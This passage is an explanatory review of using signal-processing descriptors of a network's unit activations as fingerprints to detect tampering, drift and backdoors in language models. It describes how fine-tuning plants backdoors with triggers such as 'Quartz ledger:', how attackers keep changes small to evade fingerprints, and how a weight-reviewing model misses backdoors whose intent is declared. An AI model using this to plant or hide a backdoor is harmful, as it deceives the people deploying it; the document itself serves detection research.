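# Signal-processing descriptors of a neural network's internal units as fingerprints for detecting changes to the model

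## What a change fingerprint has to detect

A change fingerprint is a short numerical summary of a neural network that should shift when somebody modifies the network. People need one because they download large language models from public hubs, hire contractors to adjust them, or use them on a provider's servers, and in each case they rely on someone else's word for what they are running. One proposal builds the fingerprint from classical signal processing. A checker records the activity of the network's internal units while it processes a fixed text, then describes each recording with measures such as autocorrelation (how strongly each value is related to the one before), kurtosis (how extreme the rare values are) or spectral entropy (how evenly the variation spreads over slow and fast oscillations). If further training disturbs these measures, the checker could use them to detect an unannounced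 change.

### Tokens, layers and units

Software splits a text into tokens, which are words and word fragments. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The usual design is the transformer. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes this design for Gemma 3 270M, a small model with 18 layers and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. The hidden state is the value of that total at a given layer and position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix to get one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities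 for the next token.

Training sets the weights, which are the numbers in the model's matrices, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, so they differ from text to text. A neuron is an element of the feed-forward part that produces one activation per token. A unit is any internal component whose activity is a single number per step, such as a neuron or one coordinate of the hidden state. A unit's trace is the sequence of values it takes, for example from the first token of a text to the last, and a descriptor is one number computed from a trace. To compare two models, a checker runs both on the same fixed inputs, called the probe set.

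### How a model comes to change

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller body of examples to give it a task, a style or a policy. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows, and r is tiny. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a matrix with 12,288 rows and as many columns holds about 151 million numbers; with r = 4, B and A together hold 98,304. Adapting two kinds of attention matrix this way cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to about 35 MB. The operator can keep that small file, the adapter, separate, or add BA into W₀ and distribute what looks like any other full set of weights.

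Fine-tuning can also install a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the question contained a wrong suggestion. For the poisoned versions, some training examples began with "Quartz ledger:" and had the user's suggestion, right or wrong, as the target answer. After training, adding that phrase made the model give the user's suggestion on nearly every prompt, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 0.88. A trigger can also be an ordinary statement or a style of writing. Some test models in *ToxScreen* (2026) react to a statement that the year is 2027, and others to prompts in Gen-Z slang.

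A probe set built without knowledge of a backdoor's trigger will rarely contain that trigger. A fingerprint can therefore detect a dormant backdoor only if installing it also changed how the model processes ordinary inputs, and attackers have an incentive to keep such changes small.

Most changes to a model are drift, meaning changes between versions, or in how the model is served, that are made without malicious intent. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release by where they happen: in the weights, in the surrounding system (instructions, safety filters, the routing of requests), or at the surface, as when a chatbot and an API behave differently under one name. Its clearest example is the identifier "deepseek-chat", which DeepSeek has offered without interruption since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026)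 treats such updates as a risk for anyone whose software depends on the old behaviour, because the address the software sends requests to stays the same.

### Changed, harmful, or descended from what?

Someone who doubts a model may want to know whether it has changed at all, whether the change does harm, or which earlier model it came from. Researchers use the word "fingerprint" in work on all three questions, so it is easy to mistake which one a method answers. In *RESF*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) distinguish tamper detection, which should establish that a deployed model is still identical to the owner's version, from intellectual property protection, which concerns lineage. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) also distinguishes monitoring a service for change from proving ownership.

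A change fingerprint has to differ clearly between a model and a lightly fine-tuned copy, while a lineage fingerprint has to stay nearly the same. For checks that use only a model's outputs, Hu and colleagues define sensitivity as the length of the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the entropy of the next-token distribution. This measures how strongly a small change to the weights alters the model's uncertainty about the next token. They search for prompts with high sensitivity but subtract a penalty for the entropy itself, because when entropy is high, the model's answers vary even without tampering.

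A fingerprint used to trace a model's lineage has to survive changes to the model rather than detect them. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) requires robustness, meaning that the signature survives fine-tuning, the removal of weights and merging with other models. It also requires that unrelated models not have similar signatures.

Change and lineage fingerprints also have different baselines. A change fingerprint must detect differences larger than the noise between two runs of one model, while a lineage fingerprint must detect more similarity than exists between models that different people trained independently. In principle, one distance measure could serve both purposes if a fine-tuned copy's distance from the original were well above the noise and well below the distance between independently trained models. But a summary chosen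 because training hardly changes it is poorly suited to finding a small backdoor, so good results in lineage detection are weak evidence that a fingerprint can detect changes.

Whether a change is harmful is harder to detect, because it depends on the update's purpose as well as on the model. Bulut planted a backdoor that made generated code send its web requests to a different host. A language model then reviewed a one-page summary of each weight change alongside a brief describing what the update was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates, but only 1 of the same 47 when the brief said that the redirect was intended. The weights were the same in both trials, and a company moving its servers to a new domain might request the same redirect.

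A descriptor-based check has no specification to compare an update against. Instead, it uses a benign reference distribution, the spread of fingerprint distances that harmless updates produce, and can show at most that an update is unusual. A guarantee about the size of a change does not establish that the update is harmless either. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) offers cryptographic proofs that an update stayed within declared limits, such as how many weights it changed. For the small model GPT-2, a proof is 1.7 MB and takes about ten milliseconds to check. The paper states that such limits constrain the model's parameters but not its behaviour.

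### What a hash already settles

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short digest. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the digest, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same digest. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015) specifies such functions for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Model publishers have begun to use them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the publisher lists every file of a model with its hash and signs the whole list with one digital signature. *BadEngram* (2026) tests a similar check against a real attack. The check passed the untouched model and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six blocks of weights that the attack had modified.

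Anyone who has the approved file, or just its digest, can use the digest to tell whether the stored file has changed, and a statistical descriptor can only do worse at this. But a digest doesn't show how much the file changed, since flipping one bit and retraining the whole model both produce a digest unrelated to the original. *Training Leaves Traces*, a 2026 paper on lineage, sets hashes aside because any modification to the weights changes the hash.

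Descriptors could still be useful where change is expected. When a customer takes monthly updates from a supplier, the digest changes every time, so the customer learns nothing from it. A valid signature proves who issued the update, but it would also be valid if the model was already malicious when the supplier signed it.

There may also be no original to compare with. Many people run quantised models, whose weights are rounded to a few bits so that they fit on ordinary computers, but the developer's signature covers only the full-precision version. Liu and Tsai (*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised models and found that none recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file bit for bit.

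Their remedy, though, is better record-keeping. In four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly by supplying a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact rounding recipe. They also tried a statistical test to separate harmless rounding differences from tampering, but it did less well. It could miss scattered edits to as many as 0.2% of the weights because the changes fell within the harmless variation, and it failed to detect a targeted edit to the token vectors. Descriptors would face the same kind of harmless variation, so they may miss similar edits.

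The case for fingerprints is strongest when the model is already running. A file check cannot detect a modification made after loading, and it does not cover the filters and routing around the model. Exact comparison of the running model's results usually fails too, because rounding errors depend on the order of operations, which varies with how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one input through one model, with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different outputs. Special routines can remove this variation when hardware and software stay fixed, but commercial services use a mix of both. Outsiders cannot rely on documents either, because none of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined published information that would let an external party verify that the model being served is the one in the provider's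 safety reports.

### What the checker can get at

To tell whether a model has changed, a checker needs an earlier version to compare it with, or at least a stored fingerprint of one. Even complete access to the suspect model can't replace this reference. With a reference, what the checker can detect depends on what they can read.

| The checker has | Has it changed? | Is the change harmful? | What does it descend from? |
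|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect file and the approved digest | Exact answer | No answer | Recognises identical copies only |
| Weights of both versions | Exact answer, with the location of every difference | Partial evidence; intent stays unknown | Testable against candidate ancestors |
| Activations of both on a probe set | Statistical answer, above numerical noise | At most "unusual" beside harmless updates | Testable, with a signature built to survive training |
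| Outputs, now and earlier | Statistical answer for the prompts tried | Only if a prompt provokes the harm | Sometimes testable |
| The suspect alone | No answer | Only by searching for a trigger or its symptoms | No answer without candidates |

Khilar reviews cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find, even with full access to the weights. The proofs do not cover the more common threat, an attacker who has to install the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples.

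The descriptors require activations, and there is reason to think that these carry information beyond the outputs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares two image-recognition networks on pictures of dogs. The networks reached the same result but diverged internally, although their early layers barely differed. Karvonen and colleagues compressed hidden states into fingerprints and needed only two output tokens to detect that a provider had quantised a model to 4 bits. Their detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random altered case above a random unaltered one, exceeded 0.999.

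Matching activations show that the model could have processed a given text, but not whether the model's own sampling step chose that text. Anthropic once had a serving fault that kept the most likely tokens from being selected, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. Descriptors of activations on a fixed text would have missed this fault because it was in how tokens were chosen.

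An outsider usually sees only a model's text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few candidate tokens. Using these probabilities, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning from one-token answers (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). By design, their test does not distinguish a backdoor from a change of graphics cards. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that users could generally rely on against a provider determined to deceive them.

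### A precedent from water treatment

Engineers have already identified physical equipment by its dynamics. In *Time Constant*, Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues (2024) measured how long a valve or pump in a working water-treatment testbed took to operate and how long the water flow then took to settle. They reduced repeated timings to eight features, some from the frequency spectrum. A linear classifier then distinguished two valves of the same model, and two pumps of the same model, without error.

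In ten hours of live attacks, the method caught all 105 attempts to switch equipment rapidly on and off, but only 5 of the 29 attacks that made flow sensors report a constant false value. Those 29 attacks didn't require any valve or pump to operate, so there was no transient to time. A neural network's fingerprint depends on the probe texts in a similar way, because a unit that they never excite leaves a flat trace whatever has happened to its weights. The network's activity also follows from its weights and input, so an attacker who trains the weights can shape both the backdoor and the trace. A valve's signature is harder to forge because it comes from friction and small manufacturing flaws. The evidence that such signatures reveal tampering in neural networks is mostly indirect and comes from methods similar to the proposed one.

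## Recording unit activity and computing the descriptors

To build this kind of fingerprint, a checker first chooses the probe set, the units and the axis to treat as time, then records the traces, centres them, computes the descriptors and combines the results across units. The formulas come from fields such as brain recording, power engineering and satellite monitoring, where the equipment supplies the sensors and the clock. In a neural network, the checker has to choose the units and the time axis, and a poor choice can change the descriptors more than an update to the model would.

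### The probe set and the units

The probe set should contain stored texts for the model to process, so that every token sits at the same position in both versions' recordings. If each version continued a prompt instead, the two would soon be processing different words, and their traces would differ for that reason alone. Tokens may still not line up if an update also changes the tokenizer, but a checker can see that change without a fingerprint.

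Feed-forward neurons and hidden-state coordinates are the simplest units to record, and there is some evidence that how a single unit varies over time relates to its role. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018) examined an older design that processes its input one step at a time and carries a memory between steps. The study scored each of a network's 128 cells on measures such as sine amplitude, then removed cells one by one. In a network for carbon dioxide data, removing cells with a higher sine amplitude tended to disturb the output more. In a network for protein data, the cells had similar scores, and removing any of them had about the same effect.

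A third kind of unit comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used dictionaries of 16,384 features, with about 20 active per token. They found that after a feature became active, the hidden state stayed aligned with that feature's direction for a time that varied widely between features.

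Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but a dictionary fits only the model it was trained on. McCann (2026, *Polymorphism Is Rotation*) applied a dictionary from one copy of the small model Pythia-70m to copies trained from other random starting points. In most layers, the dictionary reconstructed the copies' activations less accurately than a constant average would have. The old dictionary should fit a lightly fine-tuned copy much better, but a checker would still have to separate changes in the model from the dictionary's poor fit.

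Recording every unit may be unnecessary. In *Spectral Features Dominate BCG Respiratory-Event Detection*, Campero Jurado, Bousraou and colleagues (2026) selected the five sensors with the clearest breathing rhythm from the 512 pressure sensors under each sleeping patient. They scored each sensor by adding its strongest autocorrelation at lags of two to five seconds to the share of its breathing-band power near its main frequency. They repeated the selection for every stretch of recording. A checker who ranks units similarly should do so only once, on the approved model, because choosing again after an update would mean comparing different units.

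### What plays the part of time

| Axis | Values in one trace | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | One per token, often hundreds | How a unit follows a text | Depends heavily on the text |
| Layer depth | One or two per layer | How the model builds up one token's hidden state | Short; excludes neurons, which exist in one layer only |
| Training step | One per saved checkpoint | When a unit changed, and how fast | Needs the training history |
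| Simulation time | As many as the checker cares to run | Rhythms and resting states that the network produces itself | Needs a network with feedback |

Token position suits the task best, since it gives long traces and requires only the finished model. The idea goes back at least to Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*. They took the values of one hidden-state coordinate of BERT, an early transformer, across a text of up to 512 tokens, and applied the discrete cosine transform:

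f(k) = Σ x(n) cos[π(n + ½)k / N], summed over n = 0, …, N − 1

Each coefficient f(k) measures how closely the trace follows a cosine wave of one frequency. The researchers divided the 512 coefficients into five bands, kept one band at a time for all 768 coordinates, and trained simple classifiers on what remained. The highest-frequency band worked best for labelling parts of speech, the middle band for recognising dialogue acts such as apologies, and the lowest-frequency band for identifying a document's topic. On that last task, the lowest-frequency band also beat the unfiltered activations.

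The fastest band, coefficients 130 to 511, covers periods of about 2 to 8 tokens. In the formula, coefficient k completes k/2 cycles over the text, so with 512 tokens its period is 1,024/k tokens. The paper gives this band a period of 1 to 2 tokens, but its periods are too short by a factor of four, and a trace with one value per token cannot show a cycle shorter than two tokens.

Tamkin and colleagues also built the filters into BERT, restricting each fifth of the coordinates to one band, and trained the model further. A classifier's topic accuracy rose from 32.2% to 51.0%, while part-of-speech accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.4%. Frequency bands of single units thus carry information about language, and training can redistribute that information when filters force it to. These experiments did not test whether ordinary fine-tuning shifts activity between bands.

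Layer depth can serve as the time axis. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the hidden state of each passage's last token twice in each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, so each of the 4,096 coordinates gave a trace of 64 values. Over 1,000 passages, the correlation between a coordinate's values at neighbouring points was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. They then plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change and counted how many times the curve circled. The average was 10.74 turns, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers.

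These results are not very surprising. The hidden state is a running total, so neighbouring values share most of their content. Any trace that rises and falls will also circle in such a plot, because the value rises while its rate of change is positive and falls while that rate is negative. The shuffled comparison shows that the order of layers matters, but not that the orbits are unusual.

The values also grow with depth, and this trend can dominate the other descriptors. A linear rise over 64 steps has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.95, whatever the model is computing. A checker who uses this axis should first divide each layer's hidden state by its overall size.

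Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucination Detection*, recorded four quantities per layer: the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, and the running total after each. For every coordinate they kept the strongest frequency other than the constant term, then trained a classifier on these numbers to recognise false answers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 across two models and four sets of questions, and it worked best at the end of the answer. This is evidence that depth traces carry usable information within one model. But because each trace cycles through four different quantities, it probably has a pattern that repeats every four steps, so some of the frequencies may come from the recording scheme.

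Training steps are useful to a developer who has saved many checkpoints, but a customer who receives only finished models cannot record them. The hidden state's coordinate system also drifts during training. McCann found that a large rotation separated the coordinates of Pythia-70m at step 3,000 from those at step 143,000, so a single coordinate's trace may reflect this drift rather than a stable feature.

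Simulation time applies to recurrent networks, which feed their own state back at every step and can keep changing without new input. *Organizational Regularities in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) computes the standard deviation of each neuron's activity over time, then averages it across neurons. The result is 0 when the network has settled into a fixed state and 1 when every neuron flips between −1 and +1. A standard transformer's activations on a fixed text do not change, so simulation time does not apply to it.

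### The formulas

Let a trace have N values x₁, x₂, …, with mean m. Centring replaces each value xₜ with dₜ = xₜ − m, and the variance s² is the average of dₜ². Centring matters most for frequency measures, because the mean counts as a wave of zero frequency and can outweigh all the other frequencies. But it also removes the mean from the trace, so if an update raised a unit's activity by the same amount everywhere, no descriptor of the centred trace would change. The checker should therefore keep the mean as a separate entry and compute the root mean square and crest factor before centring.

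The frequency measures start from the Fourier transform, which compares the centred trace with waves that complete j = 1, 2, …, N/2 cycles over its length (for even N). For each j, compute

aⱼ = Σ dₜ cos(2πjt/N) and bⱼ = Σ dₜ sin(2πjt/N).

The power at frequency fⱼ = j/N cycles per step is Pⱼ = 2(aⱼ² + bⱼ²), or aⱼ² + bⱼ² at the highest frequency, j = N/2. The factor of 2 adds the power at the matching negative frequencies, which a one-sided spectrum like this one doesn't list separately. Dividing each Pⱼ by their total gives shares pⱼ that sum to 1.

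| Descriptor | Formula | Dynamical? |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square (RMS): overall size | √(Σ xₜ² / N) | No |
| Crest factor: height of the largest peak | largest absolute xₜ / RMS | No |
| Excess kurtosis: weight of rare extremes | (Σ dₜ⁴ / N) / s⁴ − 3 | No |
| Mean-crossing rate | number of t with dₜ·dₜ₊₁ < 0, divided by N − 1 | Yes |
| Autocorrelation at lag k | r(k) = Σ dₜ·dₜ₊ₖ / Σ dₜ² | Yes |
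| Decorrelation time | smallest k with r(k) < 1/e, about 0.37 | Yes |
| Spectral centroid: average frequency | Σ fⱼpⱼ | Yes |
| Spectral entropy: evenness of the spectrum | −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, in bits | Yes |
| Band energy: share of power in a chosen band | Σ pⱼ over the band | Yes |

The mean-crossing rate replaces the better-known zero-crossing rate because some neurons never output a negative number. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, which makes it zero for a normal distribution. Band energy requires the checker to choose a frequency band. Campero Jurado and colleagues could use 0.1 to 0.4 cycles per second because people breathe at about that rate, but there is less to guide the choice for language.

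The dynamical descriptors overlap. A trace's frequency spectrum and its autocorrelations at all lags determine each other. A slow trace will usually have a high lag-1 autocorrelation, a low centroid and few crossings, so when an update changes all three, the checker has roughly one piece of evidence.

Definitions of the descriptors also differ between fields. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) corrects kurtosis for small samples and doesn't subtract 3, while *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) subtracts 3 and makes no correction. For a trace of four zeros and four ones, the brain-recording convention gives 0.2 and the satellite convention gives −2. The satellite pipeline also weights the spectral centroid by the amplitude at each frequency instead of the power. *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness*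 (2026) divides spectral entropy by the logarithm of the number of frequencies, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Two checkers using different definitions could easily report different fingerprints for one unchanged model, so the exact code used to compute a fingerprint should be stored with it.

### Three meanings of "spectrum"

The frequency spectrum used here describes how a trace's variance divides among slow and fast oscillations. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) also compares "spectra" of internal activations between versions of a model, but these are histograms of how often each activation level occurs, regardless of order. In papers on weight matrices, "spectrum" means the singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its input in different directions. Computing them requires neither probe text nor a time axis.

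Using the same word for different measures can make evidence about one look more relevant to the others than it is. If value histograms reveal a backdoor, that gives some support for using kurtosis, which summarizes the histogram. It gives no support for using spectral entropy or autocorrelation, since shuffling a trace changes both but leaves its histogram unchanged.

### Two traces with the same values

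Suppose a unit produces the trace 0,1,0,1,0,1,0,1 in the approved model and 0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1 after an update. Both traces contain four zeros and four ones, so the mean is 0.5, every centred value is −0.5 or +0.5, and the variance is 0.25. The average fourth power of the centred values is 0.0625, which equals the variance squared, so the excess kurtosis is 1 − 3 = −2 for both.

The lag-1 autocorrelation, r(1), is the sum of the products of neighbouring centred values, divided by the sum of the squared centred values. For the alternating trace, the seven products are each −0.25 and total −1.75. The eight squares total 2, so r(1) = −1.75/2 = −0.875. It doesn't reach −1 because eight values have only seven neighbouring pairs. For the trace with a single step, six products are +0.25 and one is −0.25, which total 1.25, so r(1) = 1.25/2 = 0.625.

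The alternating trace is a pure wave at the highest possible frequency, half a cycle per step. All its power (16, by the formula above) is at that frequency, so its spectral entropy is 0. The step trace is the sum of two waves, with power 13.66 at one cycle per eight steps and 2.34 at three cycles per eight steps. Their shares of the total power are 0.854 and 0.146, so the entropy is −0.854 log₂ 0.854 − 0.146 log₂ 0.146, or about 0.60 bits.

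| Descriptor | 0,1,0,1,0,1,0,1 | 0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.25 |
| RMS and crest factor | 0.71 and 1.41 | 0.71 and 1.41 |
| Excess kurtosis | −2 | −2 |
| Mean crossings | 7 | 1 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | −0.875 | 0.625 |
| Decorrelation time | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Spectral centroid (cycles per step) | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Spectral entropy | 0 bits | 0.60 bits |
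| Share of power up to ¼ cycle per step | 0 | 0.85 |

Comparing histograms would miss this update. Centring also matters because without it, the constant term would hold half the alternating trace's power, and the trace's spectral entropy would be 1 bit instead of 0.

The dynamical descriptors also have limitations. The steady rise 1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8 also has a lag-1 autocorrelation of exactly 0.625, so that number alone is not enough to distinguish a jump from a slope. Reversing a trace in time changes none of the descriptors in the table. The decorrelation time is misleading for the alternating trace. It is 1 step, the lowest possible, even though each value can be predicted perfectly from the previous one. Using the absolute value of r(k) would raise it to 6 steps.

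Examples this small are also useful for testing software. *On the Complete Feature Set for ADHD Classification in Children and Adolescents* (2026) checks its code on signals with known answers, including constants, pure waves and an alternating signal, and keeps undefined results separate from zeros. A neural network checker needs the same separation, because a unit that stays constant throughout a text has zero variance, and computing its kurtosis or autocorrelation would mean dividing by zero. *Organizational Regularities in Recurrent Neural Networks* avoids the division by averaging raw products of activations, but the result depends on how large the activations are.

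### Rewriting the weights without changing the model

Engineers can change a network's weights without changing any of its outputs. A good fingerprint would stay the same after such changes, but the descriptors meet this requirement only partly.

The simplest case is reordering the neurons in a layer. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so applying it before or after the reordering gives the same result, a fact that *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses in a proof. If the columns of the next matrix are in the matching order, the output does not change. Each neuron's trace stays the same but has a new index. The set of descriptor values is therefore the same, but comparing neuron 17 before and after the reordering will raise a false alarm.

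Rescaling is almost as harmless. With the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, an engineer can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the network's output. This doubles the trace and its RMS, but the other descriptors in the table don't depend on scale. The output stays the same because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, which is generally not true of smoother activation functions.

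Rotating the hidden state causes much more trouble. A rotation preserves the vector's length but makes each new coordinate a mixture of the old ones. *QuaRot* (2024) describes a theorem that rotating the activations between a transformer's blocks leaves the output unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. The proof in *SliceGPT* (2024) depends on RMSNorm, which divides a hidden state by its root mean square. Because rotation preserves length, rotating before this step gives the same result as rotating after it. Matrices that take input from the hidden state can then undo the rotation, and matrices that add to it can apply it again. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models with the older LayerNorm need rewriting first, because LayerNorm also subtracts the average across coordinates.

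Suppose the two eight-value traces belong to two hidden-state coordinates, and an engineer rotates that pair by 45 degrees. Apart from a common factor, the new traces are the sum, 0,1,0,1,1,2,1,2, and the difference, 0,−1,0,−1,1,0,1,0. The lag-1 autocorrelations change from −0.875 and 0.625 to 0 and −0.25, although the model computes exactly what it did before.

Training singles out some hidden-state axes, although in theory the hidden state has no privileged basis, meaning that no set of axes is more meaningful than another. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured kurtosis across the 1,280 coordinates of a single token, which is different from kurtosis along one unit's trace. Random axes should give a kurtosis of 3 (on the scale where 3 is not subtracted), but their 200-million-parameter model gave far more. After a random rotation,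 the value was almost exactly 3, and the model's loss, its average prediction error, hardly changed.

They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Later work supports this. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a small model trained with plain gradient descent had no privileged basis. *From Attention to Activation* reduced the kurtosis of hidden states from 1,657 to 3.1 by rotating the gradients inside the optimiser and changing the softmax in attention.

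A fine-tuned copy starts from its parent's axes, so comparing the two coordinate by coordinate is reasonable after a light update, but it makes no sense between independently trained models. Across nine copies of Pythia-70m, McCann found that the rotations between the copies' coordinates looked like random draws. The comparison can also fail after a harmless update. *KurTail* (2025) trains a rotation to lower the kurtosis of activations, which makes them easier to quantise, and then merges that rotation into the weights. A supplier who prepared a release this way would change nearly every hidden-state descriptor without meaning to change the model's behaviour.

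Feed-forward neurons avoid this problem because the weights cancel the rotation before the activation function. The checker can also estimate the rotation between two versions from a batch of activations and undo it, as McCann did. This might also remove part of a real change, so neurons are the safer choice where the checker can record them.

### Short traces and particular texts

Descriptors from short traces are imprecise. For N independent, normally distributed values, the standard error is about 1/√N for the lag-1 autocorrelation and √(24/N) for excess kurtosis. With 64 values, as in the depth traces from Llama, the errors are 0.13 and 0.61. With 512 tokens, they are 0.04 and 0.22. Values in a trace along a text are rarely independent, which reduces precision further. If the correlation is 0.625 between adjacent values and is multiplied by 0.625 for each further step apart, 512 tokens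 determine the trace's mean only as precisely as about 118 independent values would.

A longer text adds frequencies to the spectrum along with data, so the spectrum does not automatically become smoother. The error in each power value stays about as large as the value itself unless the checker averages over several texts or segments. Spectral entropy also depends on length, even when divided by its maximum. It then averages about 0.88 for 64 values of pure noise and 0.92 for 512. The ADHD study computes only 7 of its 11 complexity measures on two-second windows because their 256 samples are too few for the other four, and many prompts are even shorter.

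When both models process the same text, their traces contain no randomness apart from rounding, so a difference between them must come from the model or the way it runs. Sampling error here is the uncertainty about whether the difference would appear on other texts, which a checker can estimate only by using many texts.

The content of the input text matters because a unit's trace partly follows the text's rhythm. A neuron that responds to commas will oscillate faster in a list than in a long sentence. Luo and colleagues compared ordinary documents with sequences stitched together from sentences of different documents. They measured how much of a feature's signal remained some tokens after it became active, on a scale where 1 means all of it remained and 0 means it had returned to the average. The signal faded more slowly in the ordinary documents, even though the model was the same.

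Differences between input texts can easily be mistaken for differences between models. *Interpreting Transformers using Spectral Analysis*, a Stanford student project by Jha, Mohanty and Garg, compared two copies of DistilBERT, a small transformer. One was fine-tuned to rate reviews and the other to fill in missing words. The word-filling copy had more of its activity in the high-frequency bands, but it was tested on a Wikipedia passage and the other copy on a review, so the texts could account for the difference. The review also had only 200 words, while the traces covered 512 positions, so padding probably filled much of the rest.

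A token's position in the text also affects the descriptors. *From Attention to Activation* reports that in popular models such as Llama, 98% of attention heads, the components that pick out earlier tokens, attend most to the first token. If a unit also reacts strongly to that token, the reaction can determine its descriptors. A single spike in an otherwise flat trace of 512 values gives an excess kurtosis of about 507, whatever the spike's height. A checker should leave out the first few positions or describe them separately, and keep each text the same length in both recordings.

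### Combining the units

Recording 4,096 coordinates in each of 32 layers gives 131,072 traces per text, and computing the nine descriptors in the table for each trace gives about 1.2 million numbers. With so many comparisons, some differences will look large by chance. The checker has to reduce these differences to a distance between two models without averaging away the change.

A checker should compute the descriptors for each unit's trace before averaging across units. Averaging the traces 0,1,0,1 and 1,0,1,0 gives a constant 0.5, which has no oscillation to measure even though both units alternate at every step. The checker should also compute descriptors for each text separately, because joining texts end to end would add jumps where the texts meet.

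The most sensitive comparison keeps units separate. For each unit and descriptor, the checker subtracts the old value from the new one and divides by that descriptor's usual variation. Without this scaling, kurtosis, which can reach the hundreds, would outweigh autocorrelation, which stays between −1 and 1. The root mean square of the scaled differences is one possible distance between the models. This comparison works only if each unit in the new model corresponds to the unit with the same index in the old one.

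Comparing the distribution of each descriptor within a layer removes that requirement, so reordered neurons no longer cause a false alarm. However, this comparison is less sensitive. If an update swapped the roles of a layer's fast and slow halves, every unit would change but the distribution could stay the same. A change confined to a few units, as a small backdoor might be, is also hard to detect among thousands of unchanged ones.

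## Whether the descriptors respond to real changes in a network

To test the proposal directly, an experimenter would run a model and a modified copy on the same texts, compute descriptors such as lag-1 autocorrelation for each unit's trace along the tokens, and check whether the descriptors differ by more than harmless updates would explain. No published study appears to have done this. The available evidence comes from studies that resemble this test in some ways, but most of them had a different purpose.

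Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, measured the overall size of one layer's hidden state in Llama 3.1 70B, rather than the activity of a single unit, and computed its lag-1 autocorrelation across tokens. The model was writing long accounts of its own processing, and autocorrelation tended to be higher in runs where it used words such as "loop" more often (a correlation of 0.44 over 50 runs). All the runs used the same model, so they cannot show whether the measure would detect a change to the model.

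*Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) uses the family of statistics that includes kurtosis to locate tampering, but computes them from the weights. *FNF* (2026) presents a fingerprint based on internal activity and meant to recognise a model's family. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) applies wavelets, a relative of the Fourier transform, to hidden states across layers to compare literal and metaphorical language. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reviews about 200 papers that treat language models as dynamical systems, but its practical advice concerns repetitive output, sampling and training stability rather than tampering.

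### Damage to the model or a change in the text

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) deliberately damaged GPT-2-medium, a 24-layer language model, and measured how its units' activity changed. They recorded 32 randomly chosen hidden-state coordinates in each of layers 1, 4, 7 and 10 while the model wrote 256 tokens at a time, which gave 128 traces per text. From these traces they computed an index with two parts, integration and metastability, both taken from brain research.

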